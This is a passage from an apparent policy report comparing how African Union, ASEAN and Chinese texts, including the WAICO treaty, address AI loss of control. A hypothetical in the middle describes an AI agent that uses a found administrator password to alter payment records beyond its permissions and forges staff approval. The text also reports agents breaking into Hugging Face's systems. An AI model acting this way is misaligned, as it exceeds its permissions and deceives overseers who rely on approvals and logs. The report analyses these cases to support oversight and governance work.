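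The section goes on to list threats from generative AI in three areas: the digital sphere, political systems and societies, and physical systems such as critical infrastructure. A footnote credits a British government paper, which is an annex to a discussion paper on frontier AI that the UK published shortly before the Bletchley summit. The main discussion paper has a section on loss of control, but the African Union's list includes only the other threats.

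One passage does describe harm that nobody intends. The drafters warn that complex AI systems could wrongly predict a conflict, and that each side would then raise its guard in response to the other until the conflict became real. The system is partly the cause, but it fails by making an inaccurate forecast, and people still make the decisions that follow. This is closer to an accident than to loss of control, though the broader definition in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* might include it.

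The words "catastrophic" and "artificial general intelligence" do not appear in the strategy. "Existential" appears once, in a recommendation that the African Union Commission lead Africa's participation in global debates about AI governance and "future planetary and existential risks of AI". In debates about AI, "existential risk" usually includes loss of control, so the phrase counts as "translated". The strategy does not describe any such risk or explain how it might reach Africa.

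The recommendation appears in a section on Africa's weak presence in international forums, which the strategy attributes to travel costs, lack of information about meetings, limited technical expertise and the emigration of experts. The strategy treats existential risk as a discussion among others that Africa needs to join. The sections that assign work on safety do not mention existential risk again.

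The strategy refers to autonomy in several senses, including autonomous weapons and the independence of elderly people who use robots. It raises human control by citing Resolution 473 on AI, robotics and other new technologies, which the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights adopted in 2021. The Commission monitors states' compliance with the continent's human rights charter. According to the strategy, the resolution calls on member states to maintain human control over AI and notes that this requirement should become a human rights principle.

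This wording is stronger than the BRICS leaders' promise of "ultimate authority", because individuals can claim a right against a state, but it still does not identify the threat to human control. In a later submission to the United Nations, the ACHPR discusses AI's "rapid development and use in the military domain", which shows that its concerns include weapons and surveillance by states as well as civilian software. The strategy's reference to the resolution counts as "translated".

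The tasks that the strategy assigns are more promising than its list of risks. Three of them could be useful against loss of control:

- A regional AI Ethics Board would review applications from research groups that want to develop "novel, large-scale AI systems" with significant effects on African societies.
- Public registers would list the AI systems in use, the people they may affect and any incidents.
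- African researchers would study the short-, medium- and long-term risks of AI to the continent's societies.

The Ethics Board is the most striking of these, because review before development is close to what many AI safety researchers want. But it would review only the groups that apply to it, and the companies that build frontier models, which are in the United States and China, have no obvious reason to ask an African board for permission. The research programme could take up loss of control without any change to the strategy, which does not restrict what counts as a long-term risk.

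The African Union plans a midterm review in 2027. The review would be a natural time to revise its list of risks, which dates from before companies and governments began to use AI agents widely.

### Kigali and the Peace and Security Council

African ministers and officials signed the Global AI Summit on Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) in Kigali in April 2025. The listed signatories are 52 countries, the African Union, and Smart Africa, an alliance of governments and companies. The signatories promised university programmes, open data sets, "sovereign compute infrastructure" and a fund of $60 billion. They also endorsed a panel of African scientists to study the risks, opportunities and economic effects of AI.

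The declaration does not describe loss of control, but in the preamble the signatories have regard to the "foundational outcomes" of the AI summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris. This reference links dozens of African governments that had not attended the Bletchley summit to a text that does describe the hazard, and a diplomat could point to it later. It is still weak approval, because "having regard to" a document acknowledges that it exists and matters without adopting any particular sentence of it. The Paris outcome also gave far less attention to catastrophic risk. The declaration's commitments are about capacity and ownership, so it mostly counts as "replaced".

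The African Union's Peace and Security Council, which works to prevent and manage conflict, has dealt with AI more often than any other part of the organisation. In a June 2024 communiqué, the Council asked the Commission to study AI's effects on peace, security and democracy, and to set up an advisory group that would propose options for governing AI on the continent, including its military uses (African Union Peace and Security Council, 2024). It also called for a "Global Compact on Artificial Intelligence". The specific dangers listed in the communiqué are misinformation, cyberattacks and breaches of the law of armed conflict.

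The Council returned to the subject in a ministerial video meeting in March 2025, which eight of its members attended, according to Morocco's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In *Statement of H.E. Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, Chairperson of the Commission*, the chair of the African Union Commission, Youssouf (2025), told the ministers about AI that predicts conflicts and tracks terrorist finance, then about its "potential misuse by non-state actors, cybercriminals, and terrorist groups". He wanted AI to remain a means of protecting citizens and not become "a weapon in the hands of adversaries". Each of his security examples involves a person deliberately misusing the system, so the passage counts as "absent" on loss of control. Many African governments are fighting armed groups that already use deepfakes for propaganda, which partly explains the emphasis on misuse.

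In an April 2026 communiqué, the African Union Peace and Security Council (2026) used the word "control" in two senses. It first stressed the need for Africa "to shape and control its AI technology" and to secure its "AI sovereignty". Control here means the continent's control over the technology, which foreign states and companies might deny it. The Council later called for rules in line with international humanitarian law and "meaningful human control". This passage is most likely about machines that select and attack targets, because humanitarian law governs armed conflict and "meaningful human control" is a standard phrase in negotiations on autonomous weapons.

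The sovereignty passage counts as "replaced". The passage on human control counts as "translated", but it probably covers a narrower set of systems than the same words would in a text about general-purpose AI. The African Union communiqué is mainly about weapons, while the 2025 BRICS statement is about civilian systems, so a negotiator comparing the two might wrongly conclude that BRICS and the African Union had agreed on human control.

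The communiqué also shows how slowly the African Union moves. The Council asked the Commission to "expedite" the study and a common African position on AI nearly two years after first requesting them. It also asked the Commission and the advisory group for periodic reports on emerging risks. Those reports could alert ministers to AI agents that evade their operators sooner than a revision of the continental strategy could.

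Other African Union activity in 2026 has concentrated on harm to women. The African Union Peace and Security Council (2026) held a session in March on AI and technology-facilitated violence. Whitehead (2026) reports in *African Union Calls for AI Threats and Online Abuse of Women* that in the autumn the African Union called on countries to include AI-driven threats and online abuse in their national plans on women, peace and security. These harms are serious and have identifiable victims, but they are forms of misuse and don't require a system that acts outside human control.

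### Present harms and exposure to frontier AI

Many African writers on AI want governments to spend their limited attention on harms that are already visible. In *AI Is Not Africa's Savior*, Okolo (2025) responded to the Kigali summit by warning against technosolutionism, the belief that technology alone can solve social problems. She criticizes inflated hope for AI, but a similar caution could apply to inflated fear, because both can distract officials from the schools, power supplies and institutions on which the outcome depends.

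Dersso and Habu work at Amani Africa, a research organisation in Addis Ababa that follows the Peace and Security Council. In *From Optimism to AI Realism* (2026), they argue that the Council was too enthusiastic about AI at first, in 2024, and became more realistic in April 2026, when it stressed sovereignty and the risks of dependence. They want it to go further on four subjects: autonomous weapons and drones, the energy and water that data centres use, the effect of automation on young people's employment, and surveillance that violates human rights. Their independent and fairly critical reading of the Council's work lists more risks, but still omits loss of control over general-purpose AI.

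The first subject Dersso and Habu discuss comes closest to loss of control. They point out that drones have become a weapon of choice in several African conflicts. A drone that picks its own targets is a problem of human control, and Africans could face it well before any contest with a superintelligent system. People who think of AI in terms of civilian laboratories can easily miss this.

Other African researchers, including a group at the ILINA Program in Nairobi, study the risks of frontier AI directly. The main argument for doing this from Africa is that the continent is exposed to risks it cannot influence. The African Union counts more than 1.46 billion Africans, about half of them online and affected by AI that mostly comes from elsewhere. If a model made abroad escapes its operators, its effects could reach other countries. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging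 Face, which had no part in OpenAI's training runs, and the same could happen to an African bank or ministry.

African countries are exposed to the risks of advanced AI but have little influence over its development. Their governments cannot inspect the leading laboratories, and few could threaten a developer with the loss of an important market. *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?* (Spiniello, 2026) presents the UN's July 2026 dialogue in Geneva as an attempt to widen a discussion that countries with less AI capacity have had little ability to shape.

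The two camps disagree mainly about what an African official can usefully do about frontier risk, and less about whether the risk is real. If officials can do nothing useful, present harms deserve the whole budget. But some of the work on present harms overlaps with work on frontier risk. A register that records discriminatory decisions could also record cases where an agent ignored its instructions, and experts who can audit a credit-scoring model have some of the skills needed to test an agent. Adding this second purpose would cost little. Ramaphosa's speech at the 2026 BRICS summit rests on a similar judgement.

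The overlap is only partial, since a register in Addis Ababa will not stop a laboratory in California from training an unsafe model. African states need international rules for that, and those rules depend on diplomacy. It therefore makes some sense for the strategy to place existential risk among the tasks for diplomats, but it gives them no position to argue.

### ASEAN's three levels of human involvement

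The African Union's drafters listed ASEAN's first AI guide among the international precedents for their own work. ASEAN's digital ministers had endorsed the guide early in 2024. According to The ASEAN Magazine's *The ASEAN Economic Community Digest*, it is mainly for organisations that design, develop or deploy "traditional" AI, meaning systems that classify, predict or recommend rather than generate text and images.

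ASEAN (2024) advises organisations to assess the risk of an AI system and then choose one of three levels of human involvement. With a human in the loop, the system recommends and a person decides, as when a doctor reads a program's suggestion before choosing a treatment. With a human over the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can step in, as a driver does with cruise control. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without human oversight, as when a shopping site recommends a product. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* reports that the guide recommends a human in the loop for high-risk systems.

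ASEAN's approach is far more practical than a general promise of human oversight, because an official can look at a system, estimate the damage it could do and decide whether a person must approve its decisions. It also makes clear that ASEAN does not want a person involved in everything, a point that leaders' declarations tend to leave vague. The assessment is harder for small companies, which may have nobody with the skills to do it.

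The scheme assumes that the organisation decides how much freedom a system gets and that the system stays within it, which holds for traditional AI. A program that predicts loan defaults cannot switch from advising to making decisions on its own, but an AI agent with access to other software sometimes can, by taking an action that nobody assigned to it at any level of involvement. The three levels imply that a lack of human control is dangerous, but they attribute the danger to an organisation's choice of how to use AI. The passage counts as "translated".

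### Controllability and misalignment in the expanded guide

A year later ASEAN (2025) published an expanded guide on generative AI, this time for policymakers. It covers six main risks, all carried over from 2024: mistakes and the tendency to treat AI as human, false information, deepfakes and fraud, intellectual property infringement, loss of privacy, and bias. That list alone would count as "absent", much like the African Union's.

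The drafters then added a page on "Frontier and Systemic Risks for Future Consideration", which has the clearest description of loss of control in any of the regional texts. They define frontier risks as those surrounding the use, "controllability, and value-alignment of highly advanced Gen AI systems". The risks of use include people getting help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. On controllability, the drafters report that experts disagree about when and whether AI could become "fully autonomous and independent of human constraint". Under misalignment, they describe self-improving agents that work without human oversight and pursue goals "in a way that harms human interests".

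"Controllability" is less ambiguous in the ASEAN guide than in Chinese and SCO texts, because the guide explains that the issue is whether AI could escape human constraint. Like the Bletchley Declaration, it separates this hazard from misuse, but it says more about what a failure would look like. The passage states both the hazard and its cause, and a later section recommends research on alignment, so the passage counts as "recognised".

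The guide's discussion of accountability touches on the same problem in more ordinary language. It says that the results of innovative systems can differ from "the original intentions of their creators" and recommends continuing tests to catch unforeseen behaviour. This is a fair description of harmless forms of misalignment. The guide also distinguishes safety, which it defines in terms of reducing risk to an acceptable level, from security, which it defines in terms of the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems.

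The ASEAN guide did not treat the frontier risks as urgent. It stated that they were not widespread in ASEAN at the time, and that there was "broad consensus" that current technology could not pose the risks of uncontrollable AI. That was a defensible summary in January 2025, but after the incident with OpenAI's agents eighteen months later, it is hard to justify leaving the subject for future consideration.

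### Whether ASEAN's safety work reaches frontier models

The expanded guide has nine areas of recommendations, most of which concern products that companies buy, adapt and deploy. On testing, ASEAN suggests regional benchmarks that reflect local languages and cultures. One of its examples is Project Moonshot, a free toolkit from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation that tests applications built on language models, partly by using automated attacks to provoke bad answers. On security, the guide mentions frontier risks, but its examples are AI-generated phishing messages and computer code, which are forms of misuse.

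This emphasis matches the region's place in the industry. Developers built the models that the guide presents as local successes, such as Thailand's ThaiLLM, Vietnam's PhoGPT and Singapore's SEA-LION, because leading Western models handled Southeast Asian languages poorly. They are adapting a technology to the region rather than trying to build the world's most capable model, and most ASEAN organisations that use such a model will buy it from somebody else.

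One area of recommendations, "Safety and Alignment Research & Development", does apply to frontier AI. The document acknowledges that experts still debate the technical methods for guaranteeing how a system behaves. It proposes that ASEAN bring researchers together, share findings and help national AI safety institutes communicate with one another and with institutes abroad. It does not propose that ASEAN fund alignment research, seek access to models before release, or set a capability level at which a developer must stop. ASEAN's safety work therefore includes frontier models as a subject of study, while its practical measures are for deployed products.

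ASEAN also has a responsible AI roadmap for 2025 to 2030, and in October 2025 its leaders endorsed an ASEAN AI Safety Network under Malaysia's chairmanship. The network builds on the expanded guide's idea of regular contact between national bodies. Contact alone would let members share what they learn from incidents and from tests of products on sale, but they would need an agreement with a frontier model's developer to assess it before release. Singapore is better placed to negotiate such an agreement than Cambodia or Laos, so a regional network could help by sharing access to models as well as findings.

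### An agent that exceeds its permissions

Suppose a customs authority uses an AI agent, built on a foreign company's model, to match import declarations with payments. The agent is allowed to read the payment records but not change them. It finds an administrator's password in a shared folder, uses it to correct some mismatches, and marks the corrections as approved by staff. No outsider has broken in, and nobody told the agent to use the password. An official discovers the changes a week later.

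Under the African Union strategy, the official's best starting point is the section on security, which calls for finding, resolving and isolating breaches. That would justify disconnecting the agent, but the section is about outsiders who gain access to an AI system, and here the AI system gained access to something else. The text could mislead an investigator in the same way the SCO's doctrine could.

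The official would next enter the incident in the public register, if the country had created one, and tell importers how to complain about wrong records. An independent oversight body, which the strategy also recommends, could order a remedy. These steps would help the people affected, but the official would still not know whether the agent is likely to do the same thing again, whether other authorities using the same model should disconnect it, or whom to contact at the developer. The Ethics Board would have had no role, because the model came from a company that never applied to it.

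ASEAN's 2024 guide would give an official in Southeast Asia more help before the incident. A system that can affect tax payments is probably high-risk, so under the guide a person should approve each decision. In this case a person was supposed to approve the changes, but the agent forged the approval. The safeguard would have worked only if the software had prevented the agent from approving its own changes.

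After the incident, the official could follow the reporting sequence in ASEAN's expanded guide. Staff report internally and then, where necessary, to regulators, users and other companies in the supply chain, with more detailed reports for more severe cases. ASEAN notes that existing duties to report data or cybersecurity breaches may also apply. Under the guide's idea of shared responsibility, the official would ask what the model's developer, the cloud provider and the customs authority each failed to do. An outside tester could then examine the agent before anyone switched it back on.

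ASEAN's expanded guide offers a better response than the African Union's strategy, but much of it is still a proposal. The guide calls for ASEAN to develop a "common understanding" of what an incident is, and it excludes recommendations for national policymakers. The official would find useful concepts in it but no form to fill in. Neither region's documents require the foreign developer to cooperate or set a threshold at which a national authority should order every copy of an agent to stop.

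### Regional texts and the positions of single members

| Passage | What it contains | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| African Union strategy, list of risks | Bias, privacy, jobs, access, disinformation, foreign influence | Absent or replaced |
| African Union strategy, global governance | "Existential risks", as a subject for diplomats | Translated |
| Kigali declaration | Computing power, investment, skills, with a reference to Bletchley | Mostly replaced |
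| African Union Peace and Security Council, April 2026 | "Meaningful human control", probably of weapons | Translated |
| ASEAN guide, 2024 | Three levels of human involvement | Translated |
| ASEAN guide, 2025, six main risks | Errors, fraud, copyright, privacy, bias | Absent |
| ASEAN guide, 2025, frontier risks | AI beyond human constraint, misaligned agents | Recognised |

The regions differ, but less than the last row suggests. Both documents put familiar harms first and devote most of their practical advice to them. ASEAN's expanded guide adds an accurate page on loss of control and a modest programme of research cooperation, while the African Union's strategy leaves the subject to future negotiations. Timing and scope may explain part of the gap, since the ASEAN guide came out six months later and dealt only with generative AI, whereas the African strategy had to cover subjects ranging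 from crop diseases to teacher training.

Singapore's influence probably explains another part. Singapore attended the Bletchley summit, and in 2024 it designated an AI safety institute at Nanyang Technological University. Its AI governance framework had the same three levels of human involvement four years before ASEAN's guide did. The ASEAN guide of 2025 uses Singapore's testing toolkit, language model and cybersecurity guidelines as examples. Singapore is a small state with unusual technical capacity, and it has evidently had a large influence on the region's wording. The other members accepted that wording, so it is fair evidence of what ASEAN was willing to publish, but it does not show that the governments of Myanmar or Brunei share Singapore's level of concern.

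African governments differ among themselves too. Kenya, like Singapore, became a founding member of an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, and South Africa's president has described the difficulty of controlling advanced AI more plainly than any African Union text does. The African Union has not yet adopted either country's position, but both could press for theirs in the common African position that its Peace and Security Council has been awaiting since 2024.

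In January 2026 Singapore's government published a framework for AI agents that goes further than ASEAN's guides. It advises organisations to limit an agent's access to tools and data, and to require human approval at important points. A customs official could use it to decide which passwords an agent must never be able to reach, a decision the regional guides do not help with.

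## China's international texts and the World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2026, half a year after Singapore published its framework for AI agents, China included limits on agents in the Chair's Statement of the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. The statement, which is addressed to other governments but is not binding, discusses frontier AI and human control at some length. In the same week, China and 28 other states signed a treaty founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The treaty will bind the states that ratify it, but it addresses risk only in general terms.

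### Human control in Chinese proposals, 2023 to 2025

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. China wrote it alone and invited other states to support it. Two years later, China (2025) submitted it again, to a UN commission on science and technology for development. The initiative's first paragraph warns of AI risks that are hard to foresee. It later asks developers to make AI more explainable and predictable and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". It also calls for a system of testing and assessment based on levels of risk.

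The passage counts as "translated", though it comes closer to addressing loss of control than the BRICS leaders' later promise of ultimate human authority, because it refers to the ability to control AI and makes developers responsible for it. It also refers to unpredictability, a fault in the system that can cause harm without anyone misusing it. But the document does not describe how people might lose control. It is more specific about dangers that people cause deliberately, such as terrorists using AI or states using it to interfere in another country's affairs.

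The World AI Conference's Shanghai Declaration (July 2024) has softer wording. It calls for "controllability" alongside safety, reliability and fairness, and refers to human decision-making and supervision. Its section on safety mostly covers data, privacy, hacking and disinformation. A year later the conference released an action plan, reproduced in full in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The plan describes AI as an international public good and includes safety and controllability as one of its principles. Its practical proposals include risk testing and more interpretable models.

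| Text | Wording on control | Other wording on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative, 2023 | AI "always remains under human control" | Testing by level of risk; explainable and predictable systems |
| Shanghai Declaration, 2024 | Controllability; human decision-making and supervision | Technology that people can review, monitor and trace |
| Action plan, 2025 | Safety and controllability | Risk testing and evaluation; interpretability; shared information on threats |
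| Chair's Statement, 2026 | AI "always remains under human control" | Monitoring and emergency response; guardrails for models; boundaries for agents |

The 2023 formula reappeared in 2026 in the same English words. However, the Chair's Statement does not call for models to be tested or evaluated, as both the initiative and the action plan had. It calls only for technical monitoring and risk warnings. Its general description of risk is also milder, opening with questions about ethics, data security and regulation instead of the hard-to-foresee dangers that the initiative put first.

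Other governments have adopted the sentence on human control less widely than other parts of this wording. The 2023 initiative gives all countries an equal right to develop and use AI, and SCO leaders affirmed the same right at Tianjin in 2025. Lingua Sinica's *AI Governance Agreement*, a record of Chinese AI diplomacy, traces other phrases in the SCO's separate AI statement to the initiative.

China and African governments agreed on AI provisions in September 2024, two months after the African Union adopted its strategy. According to Lingua Sinica, their action plan for 2025 to 2027 commits them to narrow the AI divide, oppose technological monopolies and prevent risks jointly, with the UN as the main channel for governance. It also establishes a China-Africa centre for cooperation on digital technology, and China agreed to facilitate 20 digital projects. These provisions mostly count as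 "replaced". The African governments did welcome the Global AI Governance Initiative, which includes a call for human control, but welcoming a whole text is weak approval of any one sentence in it, much like the Kigali declaration's reference to Bletchley.

### Xi's speech and the authority of a Chair's Statement

Xi attended the World AI Conference in person for the first time in July 2026. Yicai's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026) reports that he asked how humans can get along with "thinking machines" and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a speech to a conference in Shenzhen a month later, Stauffacher (2026) summarised Xi's four principles as openness, security and human control, inclusivity, and global solidarity. Xi's question about thinking machines treats them as something people will have to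 live alongside, which is unusual language for a head of state. He does not state the danger there, so this part of the speech counts as "translated".

Xi's commitments were about development. According to Stauffacher, he promised 5,000 training places for developing countries, early-warning systems for thirty nations, and a regional centre each for the African Union, ASEAN and the Arab League. The early-warning systems are almost certainly for weather, not for detecting dangerous AI. Veronika Blablová mentions a weather-warning system in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments by three experts for a Slovak institute. She also quotes Xi's warning against a "new historical injustice in AI". Vaid's *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi told the forum no single country should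 dominate the industry. Those passages count as "replaced", for the same reason as the BRICS paragraph on AGI.

The Chair's Statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) has an introduction, fifteen points and a closing paragraph on WAICO. It is the host's own account of the meeting, but it can read like a joint text because its introduction reports what "the Conference" recognised and stressed, and notes that participants came from more than 100 countries and international organisations. The participants did not negotiate it line by line or sign it, so nobody can cite it as something that attendees such as the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand accepted. The British Chair's Summary of the Bletchley summit had the same limitation.

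The statement is useful for understanding China's own position because China, as host, could include what it liked without having to win over ten other delegations. It shows what China is willing to say about frontier AI to an international audience, but not whether China would defend that language in a negotiation.

### Points 7 to 9 of the Chair's Statement

Point 7 covers AI's security risks in general. It calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and for rules that vary with the type and level of risk. The stated aims are to prevent "the abuse and malicious use of AI" and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. Listing these separately suggests that human control means more than preventing misuse. Monitoring and emergency response would also help against a system that evaded its operators, but point 7 doesn't describe such a system, so the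 passage counts as "translated".

Point 8 warns that upgrades to frontier AI threaten critical infrastructure in finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. It asks "global leading AI enterprises" to advance research and development prudently, equip large language models with guardrails, deploy frontier models safely, and guard against "systemic risks caused by AI".

Point 8 is new in asking companies for prudence in research, before they have a product to deploy. In the 2023 initiative, China asked states for prudence in military AI. In the 2025 BRICS statement, the leaders asked for prudence towards AGI and warned about its concentration in a few hands. A developer that took the new request seriously might delay a training run. But Point 8 sets no threshold at which a company should slow down and names no one to judge whether it has been prudent.

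"Systemic risks" is harder to interpret. In the European Union's code of practice, the term includes loss of control. In finance it means a failure that spreads from one institution to the rest, which would also fit a passage that begins with banks and power grids. The drafters use the SCO's vocabulary of security in "the use of ICTs", which usually assumes a human attacker. The timing also favours a meaning narrower than the EU's. According to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, the meeting followed tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures by the United States and China aimed at frontier models. Chinese officials worried about American models that can find software flaws would have written much the same first sentence. Still, the drafters describe the systemic risks as caused by AI and ask for remedies at the level of the model. Point 8 therefore also counts as "translated",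 though less certainly than point 7.

Point 9 comes closest to describing loss of control. Under it, AI agents must operate with "clearly defined decision-making authority and behavioral boundaries". They also need ways to trace their behaviour and raise an alert, and a stronger "endogenous security capacity" (security built into the agent). The point describes a risk from agents and their use, without mentioning malicious users, and its remedies apply to the agents.

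Point 9 remains "translated" because the definition of "recognised" requires the text to name the hazard. One could naturally infer from the boundaries and alarms around an agent that it might cross a boundary, but the text does not say so. A bank also limits what a junior employee may approve, without expecting the employee to rebel. The gap between point 9 and the Bletchley Declaration is still small, since point 9 has fairly specific measures, while the declaration names the problem of control but is vague about what to do.

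The measures would have helped with the customs agent that found an administrator's password. The agent was authorized to read payment records, so changing them crossed a defined boundary. An alert could have reached an official within minutes instead of a week. Tracing would have shown who really approved the changes, unless the agent could edit the log as well as forge approvals. Point 9 does not cover the response to such an incident, including who may shut the agent down or whether the developer must warn other customers.

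Point 10 covers only malicious use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised crime. It calls for crisis management and emergency response "on a global scale", the only such global mechanism among the fifteen points. Governments could extend this mechanism to an AI system that acted without a malicious user, because many of the first steps would be the same.

### The WAICO agreement

The signing ceremony took place on 16 July 2026, the day before the conference opened. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation meant to promote cooperation on AI and keep the technology developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

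Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the agreement by article. Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes:

- develop and apply AI in a human-centred way and make it available to all
- expand international cooperation and create an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment for AI development
- bridge the AI divide by making technologies and services more accessible
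- address AI's risks, challenges and impacts together, while promoting safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI

Risk comes last among the purposes, though the order may mean little. More importantly, the fourth purpose names no particular risk, so it would cover unemployment or a leak of personal data as much as loss of control. On loss of control it therefore counts as "absent", like the "potential risks" in the BRICS ministers' text of 2026. The purposes concerning access and non-discrimination count as "replaced".

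Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI. Like the BRICS statement, the agreement therefore does not cover autonomous weapons, and most frontier models fall within its scope.

The same article lists the organisation's functions. WAICO is to match members that need AI with members that supply it, build capacity, and coordinate development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. It is also to support joint science and open-source development, promote global governance in step with the UN, and work with other international bodies. As Magliveras describes them, these functions do not include testing models, and they do not require members to accept inspections or report incidents, such as a laboratory losing track of an AI agent.

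In the same month, Stauffacher and other partners launched a more ambitious proposal for a global compact on extreme AI risks, which names loss of human control as one of four dangers. States would agree on a shared way to evaluate frontier models, report incidents, and require a "two-key release" for the most dangerous systems. However, the proposal comes from private organisations, while WAICO is backed by governments.

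WAICO's decision-making Council can set up subsidiary bodies, so members could create a working group on testing without amending the treaty. Magliveras suggests that WAICO might one day produce legally binding principles on AI. The functions he lists give this idea only modest support, because they involve aligning and coordinating rules rather than making them.

The treaty refers only to risks and challenges. The Chair's Statement, published days later, did not need other governments' agreement, and in it China wrote about guardrails, systemic risks and the boundaries of agents. This suggests that risk language becomes more general when other governments have to sign. Genre must explain part of the difference, since founding treaties are usually general and have to last for decades. But even a general treaty could have listed human control, a phrase China had been using since 2023, among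 its purposes.

### Votes, founders and ratifications

Under Article 7, the Council needs a quorum of two-thirds of all members and decides by consensus. If members cannot reach consensus "after every effort has been exhausted", a draft passes with two-thirds of those present and voting.

With 29 members, the two-thirds quorum is 20. If all 20 vote, a two-thirds majority is 14. Magliveras gives the minimum as 13, which would be enough if one of the 20 abstained, because states that abstain do not normally count as voting. More abstentions can lower the threshold further, to ten votes if five abstain. If all 29 members vote, a decision needs 20 votes, so ten members can block it. With 38 members, a decision needs 26 votes if all vote, or 18 if only a quorum attends and no one abstains.

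These numbers matter most at the beginning, because the agreement enters into force after three ratifications (Article 15). Magliveras warns that a three-member Council could then decide with a single vote in favour. This is true only if someone abstains, since the quorum would be two and, if both voted, both would have to agree. The concern is still reasonable, because two or three governments could adopt the rules of procedure and the scale of contributions before most founders had joined.

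China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify and that 38 countries had become founding members, as Xinhua reported in Chinese. No other country seems to have ratified the agreement by early December. WAICO has founding members and a headquarters city, but its treaty is not in force unless two more states have ratified it without publicity.

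According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), eight more states signed as founders on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. With the 29 names that Lingua Sinica gives for the original ceremony, that makes 37. The spokesman did not name the thirty-eighth founder, so one figure in the table could be too low. Some states belong to two groups.

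| Group | Signed on 16 July | Signed by 31 July | Members that had not signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRICS | 6 | 7 | India, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates, and Saudi Arabia if one counts it |
| SCO | 8 | 9 of 10 | India |
| African Union | 10 | 13 of 55 | 42 states, among them Nigeria, Egypt and Rwanda |
| ASEAN | 5 | 7 of 11 | The Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Timor-Leste |

WAICO's 37 signatories include nearly all of the SCO's members other than India, a quarter of the African Union's and most of ASEAN's. India's absence makes it harder for China to move WAICO's language into a BRICS declaration when it chairs that group in 2027, because India could object. Singapore, which has done more than any other ASEAN member to put loss of control into a regional text, is also absent. Of the signatories, only Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya attended the Bletchley summit.

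No major Western economy joined WAICO. A commentary on the Hungarian site Ludovika attributes this to American hostility to AI regulation and to a European approach, based on the AI Act, that would be hard to reconcile with WAICO's. The claim about American hostility is already dated, since Stauffacher mentions a US executive order on evaluating models before release. Rivalry with China is reason enough for the United States to stay out. American frontier developers are outside the organisation, including the one whose agents broke into Hugging Face.

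### Influence, access or safety testing

Michael Caster of the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 sees WAICO as part of a Chinese strategy of building parallel institutions. In the CEIAS collection, he argues that such bodies matter for their practical work as well as their stated principles, because they bring governments together, train officials and set technical standards. Over time, he argues, this work shapes what counts as good practice, and members can carry that practice into more influential forums. He fears that it will mean state control of information with little regard for human rights law.

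In the CEIAS collection, Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis and the think tank Bruegel, describes a commercial version of the same strategy. China wants models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, to become the global default, especially where cost matters more than top performance. She doubts this will be profitable, because a company that gives away its model cannot charge much for it. However, a government could accept low profits in exchange for influence.

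The agreement gives this interpretation some support. China proposed the organisation, hosts it and ratified first. A body that matches supply with demand will often match Chinese suppliers with foreign customers. WAICO can also accept money from companies and other governments, as Magliveras notes, if the Council approves and the money does not distort its purposes. But China has one vote, like every other member, and no member has a veto once consensus has failed. How much protection these rules offer will depend on whether members that rely on Chinese training and models are willing to vote against China.

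Access is probably the main attraction for many founding members. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO is open to any state, but the UN's own dialogue on AI governance had met in Geneva earlier that month with more than 170 countries, which weakens the case for WAICO as a forum for the excluded. WAICO can add practical help. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, lists capacity-building, matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN as WAICO's priorities, and does not include safety.

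On the evidence so far, Blablová sees WAICO as a container for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries, and thinks it may be a mistake to start by reading it mainly as a body for setting norms. She expects norms to spread through infrastructure and models more than through documents. This fits the earlier record, in which partners adopted China's language on equal rights more readily than its language on human control. If she is right, the safety of the models China supplies will matter more than the wording of WAICO's texts.

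She also raises the most hopeful possibility in the CEIAS collection, that WAICO could encourage stricter testing of Chinese and other models, which she argues would make their spread less dangerous. Studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safety rules) than comparable Western ones. Members would have good reason to want stricter testing, since their own ministries and banks will be running the models.

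Jailbreaks are mainly a misuse problem, because they require a user who wants the model to misbehave. Tests for loss of control would have to check other things, such as whether an agent stays within its permissions when unobserved or interferes with attempts to stop it. Point 9 of the Chair's Statement would be a natural basis for such tests. But SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities, so at first the testers would largely come from China, and from the industry whose models they were testing. Early testing is more important for open-weight models because nobody can recall them once they are published.

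South Africa signed the WAICO agreement two months before Ramaphosa asked BRICS for a mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI. He may have chosen BRICS simply because he was speaking at its summit, and WAICO did not yet have a Council. Once the Council exists, South Africa could make the same proposal there, where India's objection would not count and China could not block it alone.

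## Chinese regulatory, planning and expert documents

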